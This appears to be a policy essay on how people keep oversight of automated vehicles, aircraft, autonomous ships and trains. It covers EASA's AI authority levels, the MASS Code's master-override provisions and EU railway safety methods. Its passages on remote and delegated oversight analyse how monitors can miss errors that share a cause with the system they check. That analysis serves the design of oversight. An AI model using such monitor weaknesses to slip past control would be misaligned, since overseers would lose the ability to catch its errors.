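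The company introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small. By February 2026 it had more than 3,000 vehicles and about 70 agents on duty at any time. That can be enough when cars need help at different times, but a power cut, flood or earthquake makes hundreds of them need it at once. After the power cut, Waymo said it would give its cars information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces the load on staff but removes a human check in conditions that are unusual for everyone on the road.

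The episode also shows a limit of treating a stationary vehicle as the low-risk outcome when help fails to arrive, as rules on automated driving generally do. One car stopped at a junction is usually just a nuisance, but dozens can hold up a fire engine, so a safety case that examines one vehicle at a time could miss the danger. The UK has suggested UN requirements for vehicles that do not receive expected remote support, which would address this directly, provided that the tests include a whole fleet.

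Authorities can also respond by restricting where the vehicles drive. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, a Fortune article from that month, cites Waymo as saying that nobody was injured and reports that the company then paused driverless freeway trips nationwide. City services continued. The ban removes the fastest roads from the cars' operational design domain, the conditions they are designed for. This protects people sooner than new training for remote staff would, since a car that doesn't recognise a police roadblock may never ask for help.

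### Driverless lorries and the observer in the cab

Lorries spend most of their time on such roads, and a long vehicle that stops in a traffic lane is harder to avoid than a car. Aurora's lorries can send remote staff questions about situations such as an unusual road closure, but the staff can't steer or brake the lorry from the control room. If no one answers, the lorry must reach safety by itself, for example by pulling off the freeway.

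Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, which made the lorries and was concerned about their prototype parts. Aurora called this person an observer and said the software remained responsible for all the driving. Neither Texas nor the federal government had demanded the change.

An observer's duties need to be clear before the lorry leaves the depot. An observer who must be ready to brake is supervising in real time and needs the attention checks that Regulation 171 requires for an ordinary driver. Having a person in the seat does not ensure safety, as the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, showed in 2018. If the observer only records how the lorry behaves, the safety case must show that the lorry would be safe with nobody in the cab.

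However, a person on board can do physical work that remote staff cannot. US federal rules require the driver of a lorry stopped on the road to set out warning triangles or similar devices within ten minutes. A driverless lorry has nobody on board to do this. In October 2025, the federal regulator for lorries gave Aurora a temporary waiver to use flashing beacons on the cab instead.

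## What does aviation ask of pilots, controllers and the systems that advise them?

Airliners still fly with two pilots, and controllers on the ground keep aircraft apart, so European aviation policy on AI starts with software that helps these trained people do their jobs. The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and drafts EU aviation safety rules, has spent several years working out how much such software may decide. Most of its material on AI is still guidance, and it mainly concerns systems that learn from data, not conventional autopilots, which follow rules that engineers wrote.

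### Who decides, who acts and who can override

EASA ranks AI systems by how much authority the person using them gives up. Issue 2 of its Concept Paper (2024) defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval, and it sets out Levels 1A to 3B. A paper EASA (2026) presented to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities also describes a Level 0. In the table, the Level 0 example is illustrative and the others are EASA's.

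| Level | Who decides | Who acts | Who can override | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: background information | People, without using the software directly | People | Nothing to override | Software that sorts a control tower's radar recordings |
| 1A: augmentation | The pilot or controller | The pilot or controller | The pilot or controller | A cockpit display that picks out nearby aircraft |
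| 1B: assistance | The pilot or controller, with suggestions | The pilot or controller | The pilot or controller | An assistant that suggests where to divert |
| 2A: cooperation | The person, or the software under the person's direction | The software | The person, at every step | Software that sets up the aircraft for landing |
| 2B: collaboration | The person and the software | Both, sharing out tasks as they go | The person, for any action | A virtual co-pilot beside a single human pilot |
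| 3A: safeguarded automation | The software | The software | A person, after an alert, when safety requires it | Drones whose ground operator can end a flight |
| 3B: unsupervised automation | The software | The software | Nobody | Software that controls a sector of airspace alone |

The conflict alert for air traffic controllers could move up this scale in small steps. An AI system that only flags two converging aircraft is at Level 1A, and one that also suggests a turn is at Level 1B. If the system sends the turn instruction to the aircraft while the controller watches and can cancel it, the system is at least at Level 2A. At Level 3A, the controller would step in only after an alert.

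The level describes authority, and EASA assesses danger separately. Each system gets one fixed level, based on the most it can do, and a developer in doubt should assume the higher one. The border between Levels 1 and 2 is still unclear. Issue 2 first states that the user carries out all actions at Level 1, but a later note allows automatic actions there too. Issue 2 also places software that automatically carries out a pilot's own decision at Level 2A. A supplier could use this inconsistency to argue for the lower level and its lighter requirements.

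The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, insists that humans remain "the sole decision-making authority" and warns against giving AI even limited operational authority, according to *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale article on EASA's plans. That position would rule out Level 2B and everything above it. However, aviation already restricts human discretion in one emergency because of an accident in which people overrode an automated system.

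### Überlingen: the controller or the machine?

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo aircraft were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations, and maintenance had disabled the visual conflict warning. About 43 seconds before the aircraft collided, the controller told the Tupolev to descend.

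Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems on the two aircraft issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. These systems exchange signals so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. The Boeing's crew followed the system's instruction, but the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, who repeated the order to descend without knowing what either system had advised. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

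The pilots' guidance was unclear about which instruction took priority. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, clarified that pilots must follow the collision avoidance system even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. EU rules now require the same. Once a pilot reports an instruction from the system, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

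A collision-avoidance system resembles Level 1B on EASA's scale in function, since it recommends a manoeuvre and the pilot flies it. The scale would give the pilot full authority, but the law leaves the pilot little choice about whether to follow the recommendation. The scale therefore describes who operates the controls better than it describes how free that person is to disagree with the system.

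The rule makes sense because pilots have only seconds to act, the advice to each crew works best if the other crew follows its own, and the controller's radar picture may be several seconds old. These reasons don't justify obeying software in general, because few advisory systems coordinate both sides of a conflict. People also kept a role in improving the system. At Überlingen, the software did not reverse its advice when both aircraft descended, and engineers later improved its ability to do so.

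### What pilots and controllers must learn from the system

A pilot who may overrule software needs a basis for doing so. EASA's definition of explainability requires information to be understandable, reliable, relevant and timely, and to have "the appropriate level of detail". EASA distinguishes operational explainability, which serves pilots, controllers and others who use the system at work, from development and post-operational explainability, which serves the engineers who build or maintain the system, the authorities that certify it and the investigators who examine accidents.

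Issue 2 sets numbered objectives for both. The table applies the objectives for operational use to a Level 1B assistant that suggests a diversion airport when a passenger falls ill.

| Aspect | What the developer should do | The diversion assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Give clear information with which the user can judge whether the output is appropriate | Shows that it ranked airports by flying time and distance to a hospital, and which weather report it used |
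| Detail | Match the amount to the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and trust | Gives one line during a busy descent and a full comparison in cruise |
| Timing | Decide when explanations appear, and offer more on request | Gives its reasons before the crew changes course |
| Reliability | Ensure that explanations are valid, and warn of conditions in which the system is unsafe | Warns that the wind is outside the range for which its designers tested it |

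An explanation may also include the assumptions behind the system's training, the weight it gave each factor and any trade-off between cost and safety. That trade-off could matter a great deal to a crew. In a medical diversion, for example, the system may have ranked a sensible-looking airport first because the airline has spare aircraft there.

Some explanation has to happen in training. Pilots who have learned how a system works can interpret its behaviour for themselves, which EASA calls "latent explainability". During the flight, the crew should hear about an action beforehand if it affects how they fly. For example, they need to know before software lowers the landing gear, because the gear slows the aircraft. In an emergency that leaves no time to read, the explanation can come afterwards.

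Two of these objectives need more work. EASA suggests that users who trust a system may accept less detail, but those users may also be the least likely to check it, so giving them less detail could strengthen automation bias. The objective that explanations be valid is a single sentence, with no suggested method for meeting it. A developer could show that pilots find an explanation clear without showing that it describes what the software did.

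Existing EU design requirements also serve pilots better than controllers. Certification standards for large aeroplanes already require designers to make cockpits usable and to help crews manage errors. EASA considers these standards sufficient for Level 1A and adds explainability objectives from Level 1B upwards. In 2024 it found that EU law had no comparable requirements for designing air traffic control equipment around the people who use it, so a new rule on AI there would have almost nothing to build on.

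### What engineers and investigators must be able to reconstruct

To make a system explainable during development and after operation, the developer has to identify who needs explanations and choose methods that provide them. Some methods explain a whole model, while others explain a single output, for example by highlighting the parts of a camera image that led the software to identify a runway. The system must also estimate its confidence in its outputs and monitor whether its inputs stay within its operational design domain.

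Recording requirements are more concrete in aviation than in the AI Act, which doesn't specify what most logs must contain. Recording should start automatically, no later than the system does, and continue for as long as the system runs. Investigators must be able to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and see where communication between person and software broke down. That may require voice recordings or images of what a controller did at the workstation. Airborne systems also need memory that can survive a crash.

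These duties apply at every level from 1 to 3. At Level 3B they are the only explainability duties left, because there is no pilot or controller to inform during the operation.

### The 737 MAX: a function that pilots did not know about

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen without latent explainability. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when a sensor showed that the nose was too high. MCAS used no machine learning and relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing left it out of the pilots' manuals. The company expected pilots to treat any MCAS fault as a runaway stabiliser, an emergency they already trained for, and to respond within about four seconds.

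On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 made MCAS push the nose down again and again. The pilots raised the nose more than 20 times, but MCAS could restart five seconds after they stopped. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A day earlier, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and overrode MCAS by cutting the power to the stabiliser's motor. To do this, pilots had to work out that they needed to override the system while several other warnings were sounding.

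Boeing told airlines about MCAS after the Lion Air crash, so pilots' ignorance of the system explains less of the next one. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 cut the electrical power to the stabiliser motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the stabiliser by hand. They appear to have restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died. Telling pilots about a function does not protect them if the override fails when they need it.

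Under one of EASA's principles for Level 2, a task may never be assigned to the person and the software at the same time. This principle would have exposed the problem on the 737 MAX, where the pilots and MCAS were moving the same stabiliser in opposite directions. Boeing's redesign compares two sensors, lets MCAS act only once per event and limits its force so that pilots can always counter it. Pilots also had to train for it in a simulator. The three design changes probably matter most, because they make it less likely that the crew will have to rescue the aircraft.

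### How dangerous may a machine-learning error be?

EASA also restricts machine learning according to the harm a failure could cause. Aircraft software has development assurance levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, through B (hazardous) and C (major) to D (minor). Under Issue 2, EASA would at first accept systems trained on labelled examples only at level C or below, and systems that find patterns in unlabelled data no higher than level D. Similar limits apply to air traffic software. The limits exist because developers do not yet have accepted methods of proving, for the most critical functions, that a model will perform well on data it was not trained on.

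EASA told Halldale that its first proposed rules initially limit how critical an AI system's function can be and forbid safety-related systems to keep learning in service. Developers must retrain the model offline and introduce the new version as a controlled change.

EASA is considering an exception, however. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft of Issue 3 would reduce the required assurance by one level for AI that makes flying safer overall. An EASA board would decide whether to allow the reduction, which would not apply to the most catastrophic failures. Issue 2 had ruled out any such reduction inside AI components. In principle, a function at level B could then drop to level C, where EASA already accepts some machine learning.

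The argument for this exception is sound as far as it goes. Certification has traditionally counted the harm when equipment fails but given no credit for accidents that it prevents. The difficulty is evidence. The draft would let developers gather data in "shadow operations", in which the software runs without influencing the flight. For large aeroplanes, the usual target for a hazardous failure is fewer than one in ten million flight hours. A standard statistical rule puts the evidence needed at three times that figure:

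failure-free hours for 95% confidence ≈ 3 ÷ 0.0000001 = 30 million

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need ten years to accumulate 30 million flight hours. Shadow operations can reveal common faults much sooner, but they can't by themselves support a claim about faults this rare.

### From guidance to binding rules

The Concept Papers are not binding by themselves, but EASA already applies them to certification projects through "special conditions", which are requirements written for one product. *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* (Dubois) identifies systems that warn of a runway overrun as the first candidates, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. A manufacturer may therefore have to meet some of these objectives before any general rule exists.

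EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They respond to Article 108, the AI Act's link to civil aviation law. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the scope as Levels 1 and 2 and systems that learn from data. The proposal contains general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics.

A second proposal, planned for 2026, would connect these standards to the rules that airlines, manufacturers and air traffic services already follow. EASA's plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 sets of rules to amend, from pilot licensing to ground handling. On 10 September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the second proposal as still to come. Comments on the first proposal had closed in March, but EASA had not yet published its responses. Once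 both proposals are final, the European Commission must still adopt the changes to EU regulations, so airlines and control centres are unlikely to face binding duties soon.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes in use. It has no scale of shared authority like EASA's. The FAA plans to start with simpler, lower-risk applications under the existing certification system. It also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility belongs to the people who design and use it. EASA writes of "human-AI teaming" and virtual co-pilots, though it concedes that software has no situation awareness of its own. The FAA's wording is the safer guide for training, since a pilot may expect a "teammate" to notice trouble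 that the software can't detect. EASA's scale is more useful to a designer, who must decide which tasks to hand over.

### What replaces a person who watches

The draft of Issue 3 extends EASA's guidance to Level 3, covering operations in which the human user is remote or absent. EASA (2026) announced the draft in June, took comments until 12 August and still lists it as a proposal. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two replacements for continuous supervision. With remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. With delegated oversight, a separate technical system does the monitoring in place of a person.

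Remote oversight depends on the system detecting its own problems. If it misreads a situation but registers no uncertainty, it won't alert the operator. Several aircraft may also need help at once, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco power cut, and an aircraft can't simply stop where it is. EASA's conference paper tells authorities that having a human "in the loop" is not enough and suggests they ask whether the person's role is realistic in abnormal operations. For remote oversight, that question should include how many simultaneous alerts one operator can handle.

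Delegated oversight avoids fatigue and distraction, but its value depends on how independent the monitor is. A simplified calculation shows why:

undetected errors = *p* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*]

Here *p* is the rate of dangerous errors, *s* is the share whose cause also stops the monitor from detecting them, and *m* is the share of the remaining errors that the monitor misses. Suppose the AI makes one dangerous error in 100,000 flights and *m* is 1%. If the two systems never fail for the same reason, one error goes undetected in every ten million flights. If a tenth of the errors come from a shared cause, such as a faulty sensor, one goes undetected in about every 920,000 flights, nearly 11 times as often.

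According to the blog post, EASA intends both arrangements to satisfy the AI Act's requirement of effective human oversight. Remote oversight can meet the requirement if the operator has enough time and information. Delegated oversight is harder to reconcile with it, because the overseer is another machine. EASA has some freedom, since aviation rules need only take Article 14 into account. It could also argue that people exercise control in advance by setting the monitor's limits, much as regulators did when they told pilots to obey the collision-avoidance system. But that instruction covers one well-understood emergency, while a monitor for a whole flight would also have to handle situations its designers never considered.

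Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035, or Level 3B systems before 2050. Before then, the agency has to decide who is accountable for the software's decisions. Issue 2 keeps the pilot or controller accountable at Levels 1 and 2. Level 3B systems have no pilot or controller, so the company that operates the system, the company that built it, or both would have to take responsibility.

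## What control must a ship's master keep over an autonomous ship?

Every autonomous ship should have a human master, the person in command, who is responsible for its safe operation at all times and has the means to intervene. The master may work ashore. These provisions are in the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), issued by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. They settle part of the question of who answers for an autonomous ship. Aviation regulators have yet to decide who answers for a system that no pilot or controller supervises.

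### A voluntary code, with binding rules planned for 2032

The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111), and it took effect on 1 July. It isn't mandatory, so its provisions use "should" rather than "must". The authorities of the flag state, the country that registers a ship, decide whether the ship and its supervision are safe enough.

The Code covers cargo ships under SOLAS, the main convention on safety at sea, and the remote operations centres from which people run them. It excludes warships and high-speed cargo craft. A ship comes under the Code only if its technology supports or replaces work that the crew would otherwise do, either autonomously or by remote operation, and the flag state finds the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. A ship with a full crew can therefore come under the Code for a single function, such as collision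 avoidance.

The IMO plans to start developing a mandatory code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032 (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). Several delegations called that timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 (IMO, *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session*). Before the mandatory code takes effect, governments will try out the voluntary Code in an "experience-building phase". The working group ran out of time in May to discuss how this phase should work, and the committee put the task on the agenda for its December meeting. That meeting is scheduled for 14 to 18 December (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026), so in early December there was still no decision.

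### What the people in charge must be able to do

Under paragraph 8.7 of the Code, the crew and remote operators who manage an autonomous ship should be able to understand the system's outputs, supervise it, verify its decisions "as appropriate", and intervene or override it. These abilities resemble those in Article 14 of the AI Act, but the Code adds the demanding condition that the people responsible should always be able and prepared to take over autonomous functions without putting the task at risk. They should also have ample time and enough information to gain situation awareness.

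Paragraph 10.7 turns this into software requirements. Operators need accurate, timely and unambiguous information, and they should be able to check at any time how well the system is working. They should also be able to override it "in a time frame that minimizes risk and disruption to ongoing operations". The acceptable time therefore varies with the ship and its surroundings. A one-minute delay may be harmless in mid-ocean but cause a grounding in a narrow channel.

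For navigation, paragraph 16.5 adds that the override should be simple, work immediately and be independent of the system it controls. Independence matters because a stop button inside the navigation software may freeze with it. A flag state can waive chapters in this part of the Code, depending on the ship's functions and operating plan, but it would struggle to justify a waiver for a ship that steers itself. Paragraphs 8.7 and 10.7 apply in every case.

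An override from ashore depends on the communications link. If the link fails or becomes too slow, the ship may have to enter a predefined fallback state, such as holding its position or anchoring. The Code distinguishes this from a "degraded state", in which one system has left its operational design domain but the ship as a whole can still operate within its limits. Once the ship exceeds those limits, it should enter a fallback state, and if it can't, contingency plans apply. A ship may need several fallback states, because stopping can be safe in open water but dangerous in a busy shipping lane.

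Under paragraph 9.10, companies should keep logs for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct all remote operations and automated decisions. Flag states and accident investigators can request them. The AI Act requires at least six months for high-risk systems. Some voyages last longer than 30 days, so the record of a near miss could be deleted before the ship reaches port, unless somebody recognises that it matters and saves it.

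### Moving command between ship and shore

The master may work ashore only if nobody is on board. Remote operators can steer a ship that has a crew, but its master should then be on board, so the master can be in command while someone else steers from elsewhere.

Suppose a master and a small crew take a cargo ship out of harbour and leave it by boat, and a master ashore then takes command. The Code allows this because several masters may be responsible during one voyage, as long as only one is responsible at any moment. Before taking command, the new master should have enough time to gain situation awareness and become familiar with the ship and the remote operations centre. This would include learning about nearby traffic, the weather, the voyage plan and any faulty equipment.

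For the technical transfer of control, the ship and the centre must be able to synchronise all the necessary information. Only one location can have control at a time, both must clearly show which one has it, and the ship must remain under control throughout. The transfer should also work during an emergency at the centre, when it is difficult to give the next master enough time. If a fire forces staff to leave, a second centre can take over quickly only if somebody there has already been following the ship.

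The rule on people on board also conflicts with the Code's chapter on rescue. A ship without a crew should carry rescue equipment that works without one, and the people it rescues should be able to talk to the remote operations centre. But once aboard, those people are "persons on board", so on a literal reading the master should be there too. The IMO surely did not intend a ship to wait for its master before picking up survivors, so the mandatory version should make an exception for them.

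### Does required oversight contradict autonomy?

Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, argues that requiring human oversight seems to contradict the Code's own definition of an autonomous ship. She finds it unclear why a human must oversee systems that work without human intervention, or whether any function is completely autonomous if a human must oversee it. She worked from a late draft of the Code and saw further support for her objection in its rules on minimum crew levels.

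The final text answers the logical part of this objection. It defines equipment as "autonomous" if its makers have designed and verified it to determine actions without human intervention "under specified conditions", and an autonomous ship as one that can operate independently of people "to a varying degree". Both definitions describe what the technology can do, whether or not anyone is watching. Software can choose and carry out a change of course while an operator on the loop follows it and can cancel it. The rules on crew levels also don't require people on board, because the flag state can assign the required roles to remote operators.

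Friedman's practical doubt is harder to dismiss. If people must always be ready to take over, the company can't leave any autonomous function entirely to the software. The Code doesn't specify how closely people must watch. It counts both humans and software as "agents" that can supervise a function, but doesn't explain how far supervision by software reduces the work left for people. One flag state might accept a master who responds only when a monitoring program raises an alert, while another might require a continuous human watch. The text could support either approach, but the resulting ships would differ greatly in autonomy.

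### Responsible but unable to act

Another objection is that a human should be in command, but giving someone the title of master may not be enough. Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, warns of a "capability gap", in which a master is responsible for a ship without the information, time, authority or means to control it. The Code does not resolve the separate question of who pays for an accident.

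The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea obliges flag states to require masters to help people in danger. A master ashore could not fulfil that duty if the ship had no working means of lifting people out of the water. Leite Neves da Luz points out that the ship's design would then make it impossible to comply with international law.

He identifies four conditions for real control. The table sets the Code's provisions against them and adds the main questions that remain.

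| Condition | What the Code provides | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Accurate, timely and unambiguous information from explainable software | How to test whether the master understands it |
| Time | Ample time to gain situation awareness, and an immediate override for navigation | The minimum time and the longest acceptable signal delay |
| Organisation | One master at a time, with overriding authority and clear lines of responsibility | How many ships one master may command, and which tasks the master may delegate |
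| Evidence | Logs that allow a complete reconstruction | Whether 30 days is long enough |

The Code therefore recognises all four conditions but sets few limits that an inspector could measure. The IMO committee postponed a Saudi proposal on human-automation interaction to the experience-building phase, and saw no need yet for separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks.

Leaving out fixed numbers makes sense because a small freighter and a 400-metre container ship need very different amounts of time to avoid a collision. However, shipowners can choose where to register their ships, and they may choose a flag state that accepts thin staffing. The Code also makes the master responsible at all times, even when the company provides too few staff or a poor connection. The objection remains largely valid until flag states set their own limits.

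Leite Neves da Luz wants the experience-building phase to test transfers of command, weak connections, competing alerts from several ships and overrides under time pressure. He also argues that near misses and failed interventions may teach more than routine voyages. That seems right, because voyages on which nobody has to take over reveal little about how well a takeover would work.

### Can a neural network be "explainable at all stages"?

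Paragraph 10.4 calls for software whose decision-making processes are all transparent and "explainable at all stages" of its use. This is difficult to achieve with a neural network that recognises vessels in camera images, because the network learns from labelled pictures by adjusting millions of numbers that don't form a rule a master could read.

A ship's software can apply the wrong give-way rule if it misidentifies another vessel. When the paths of two motor vessels cross, the one that has the other on its right must normally keep clear. The software might therefore hold the ship's course when a motor vessel approaches from the left. But if the other vessel is a yacht under sail, the ship must normally keep clear of it. If the recognition network misclassifies the yacht as a motor vessel, the ship could hold its course even though the yacht has no duty to manoeuvre.

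Leite Neves da Luz proposes a functional reading of paragraph 10.4, under which an explanation is sufficient if it lets people judge whether an output is reliable within the system's operational design domain. If the paragraph instead required an account of every step of the calculation, no large neural network could comply in any useful sense. The paragraph's second sentence also supports the functional reading, since it describes the goal as an "appropriate understanding" among relevant personnel, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation.

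On that reading, a vessel-recognition network could be acceptable if:

- the master can see its label for each vessel beside the camera image and the radar track
- training covers the kinds of vessel, light and weather in which it makes most mistakes
- it warns the master when conditions leave its operational design domain or when its sensors disagree
- auditors can examine its training data, test results, software versions and logs

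A confidence score would help only if the developer had checked it against real results, for example by confirming that about 900 of 1,000 labels scored at 90% were correct. Even a well-tested score may be wrong for a type of vessel missing from the training data. The camera image and radar track matter more, because they give the master independent grounds to disagree with the network.

General training alone wouldn't be enough. Under the Code's rules on alerts, an operator should be able to call up at least the cause of an audible alert and information that helps with the decision. "At all stages" also means that the company can't rely on an old explanation after an update. If engineers retrain the network to recognise fishing boats better, they need to check whether it has become worse at recognising yachts.

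The Code has no test for any of this. The European Commission's *Union submission to the 111th session of the International Maritime Organization* (2026), a draft proposal for standards on AI in navigation and communication equipment, warns that a system may work well in familiar conditions but fail in extreme weather, with degraded sensors or with a new vessel design. It also argues that the IMO's framework for autonomous ships will not provide sufficient procedures for assessing transparency or human oversight. The EU has an interest in common standards because its marine equipment law must take the AI Act's requirements into account. The IMO does not list the proposal among those the committee considered in May, so each flag state must still decide what evidence it will accept.

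### Two ships, two collision alerts

Suppose one master ashore is responsible for two ships with nobody on board, a small coastal freighter and a large bulk carrier. Both send collision alerts at the same moment because their software cannot reliably predict what the other vessel will do. The figures below are illustrative. The last column is the first figure minus the second.

| Ship | Time until the vessels are closest | Time needed to manoeuvre clear | Last time to decide |
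|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal freighter | 10 minutes | 3 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Bulk carrier | 12 minutes | 8 minutes | 4 minutes |

The freighter will reach the other vessel first, but the bulk carrier needs a decision sooner. If the master needs three minutes for each ship and starts with the freighter, the decision for the bulk carrier comes after six minutes, which is two minutes too late. Starting with the bulk carrier allows both decisions to be made in time, after three and six minutes. An alert screen that sorts ships by time to collision would therefore put them in the wrong order.

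The right order helps only if the master is quick enough. If *t* is the time needed for each decision, the master can save both ships only if:

*t* ≤ 4 minutes and 2*t* ≤ 7 minutes

The limit is therefore three and a half minutes per ship. A master who needs four minutes for each will be too late for one of them, whichever ship the master handles first.

The Code allows each ship only one master at a time, but has no express rule against one master commanding several ships. Other provisions make this hard to justify without more staff. Each ship needs its own document on minimum staffing, and the centre needs a plan for its watches that every flag state involved has approved. Adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may mean reviewing that approval. Dedicated operators, including the master, should also be able to take control of a ship in an emergency until it is over, which one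 person can't do for two ships at once.

The Code offers a partial solution. A workstation that shows alerts from several ships should group them by ship and let the operator delegate one ship's alerts to another workstation. The master could keep handling the bulk carrier and pass the freighter's alert to a qualified colleague, while remaining responsible for both ships. Transferring command of the freighter would probably take too long, because a new master would first need to become familiar with the ship.

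Delegation works only if the colleague is free and already knows roughly what the freighter is doing. Fog or a failed satellite link can affect both ships at once, so alerts may coincide more often than a company assumes. A flag state should therefore require the centre to handle simultaneous alerts in a realistic trial before approving one master for two ships. If the trial shows that each ship needs its own qualified person on standby, the company will save little by sharing the master.

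## What do railway and machinery rules require?

A train or a container truck can usually stop and wait for help, while a ship keeps moving as its master considers an alert. Railway and machinery rules define the human role more tightly than the maritime code does. A railway company that relies on a person as a safeguard must show that the safeguard works. EU law limits the commands that a remote supervisor can give to driverless machinery.

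### From driver to unattended train

The rail industry uses five grades of automation, which the international standard IEC 62290 defines for urban railways.

| Grade | Who drives | Who watches the track |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver, by sight | The driver |
| 1 | The driver, with a system that brakes if the train breaks a speed limit or passes a stop signal | The driver |
| 2 | Software between stations, with a driver ready to take over | The driver |
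| 3 | Software, with an attendant on board | Nobody at the front |
| 4 | Software, with no staff on board | Nobody on board |

Metros have run at grade 4 for decades, mostly in tunnels or behind fences and platform doors, whereas main lines have level crossings, animals and fallen trees. The EU's 2023 specifications for main-line signalling, which the EU Agency for Railways helps to draft, cover automatic operation only up to grade 2. A company that wants to go beyond grade 2 must itself justify whatever replaces the driver in watching the track.

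Detecting obstacles in time is difficult because trains take so long to stop. A train travelling at 160 km/h that brakes at 0.7 m/s² needs about 1,400 metres to stop, so its sensors would have to recognise a person from farther away than that. Human drivers often can't do this either, so how good the software must be is debatable. In Germany, Siemens and its partners started the safe.trAIn project in 2022 to develop a safety argument for AI-based obstacle detection on driverless regional trains.

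### When a change needs an independent assessor

The EU's common safety method for railways is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013). It applies to technical, operational and organisational changes, whether or not they involve AI. If a change affects safety and no national rule settles the matter, the company proposing it decides whether it is significant, using six criteria:

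- the worst credible result of a failure
- how new the change is to the railway sector or the company
- how complex it is
- how hard it would be to monitor the change and intervene
- how hard it would be to reverse
- its combined effect with recent changes that the company judged insignificant

The last criterion suits software that developers often retrain, because a series of small updates can add up to a significant change. The AI Act's exemption for older systems has no such test.

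For a significant change, the company must identify all reasonably foreseeable hazards, record each one with its safety measures and the organisation responsible, and show that the measures work. An independent assessor examines both the process and the results. The assessor may belong to the same company if the assessor is competent and independent enough. The company can reject parts of the assessor's report if it documents its reasons. The company itself then declares that it has the risks under control.

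The weak point is the first decision, when the company judges whether a change is significant. If it decides the change is insignificant, it only has to keep documents that justify this, and no assessor has to review them before the change takes effect.

### Proving that a human safeguard works

Suppose software and a signaller both check camera images of a level crossing for trapped cars before a train gets a clear signal. Under the regulation, the "technical system" includes the design of the signaller's screen but not the signaller's actions. The signaller counts as a "barrier", a safeguard outside the system.

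The regulation sets targets for failures that could lead directly to a fatal accident. If the accident would typically kill many people, the company need not reduce the risk further once it shows that the failure occurs no more than once in a billion operating hours. If the accident would affect very few people, the figure is once in ten million hours. The company may use a less demanding target if a barrier stands between the failure and the accident, but it must demonstrate that the barrier achieves the same level of safety. In simplified form:

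software failures per hour × share that the signaller misses ≤ target

If the target is one failure in ten million hours and the software fails once in 100,000 hours, the signaller may miss at most one in 100 of the software's failures. A signaller who misses one in ten would let through ten times as many as the target allows. The calculation also assumes that the signaller can see what the software missed. If a lorry hides the trapped car from the only camera, the signaller can't see it either.

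The regulation requires risk estimates to be robust enough that minor changes in the assumptions don't lead to significantly different requirements, but it doesn't prescribe how to measure the signaller's error rate. A robust estimate is hard to produce because human attention varies. A signaller who misses 1% of failures in a morning test might miss 3% at 4 a.m. The company would need to test signallers on realistic shifts or build software that relies on them less.

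The regulation also bars a company from assigning another organisation a safety requirement that exceeds that organisation's responsibility and control. A hazard transferred to another organisation counts as controlled only when the recipient has evaluated the risk and everyone concerned has agreed on a solution. A supplier therefore can't fix a defect just by writing "the signaller shall check" in the manual. Corrêa and colleagues found no comparable duty in the AI Act to cooperate before first use.

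### Why rail software standards suit programmed logic

EN 50716, the European standard for railway software since 2023, requires developers to specify what the software must do, write code that does it and test the code against the specification. This works well for signalling logic because an assessor can trace a rule such as "never clear this signal while the track ahead is occupied" from the specification to particular lines of code, and then to the tests.

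A neural network that detects people on the track has no lines of code that define a person. It performs much the same multiplications and additions on every image, so testing it on a single image can run nearly all the code but show almost nothing about how the network will perform on other images.

This matters for the common safety method because meeting the failure targets is not enough. The company must also use processes set out in acknowledged standards to control systematic failures, which the European Commission defines as failures that recur "under some particular combination of inputs". A network that always misses people in grey coats at dusk fits that definition, but standards written for programmed logic offer little help with a gap in the training data.

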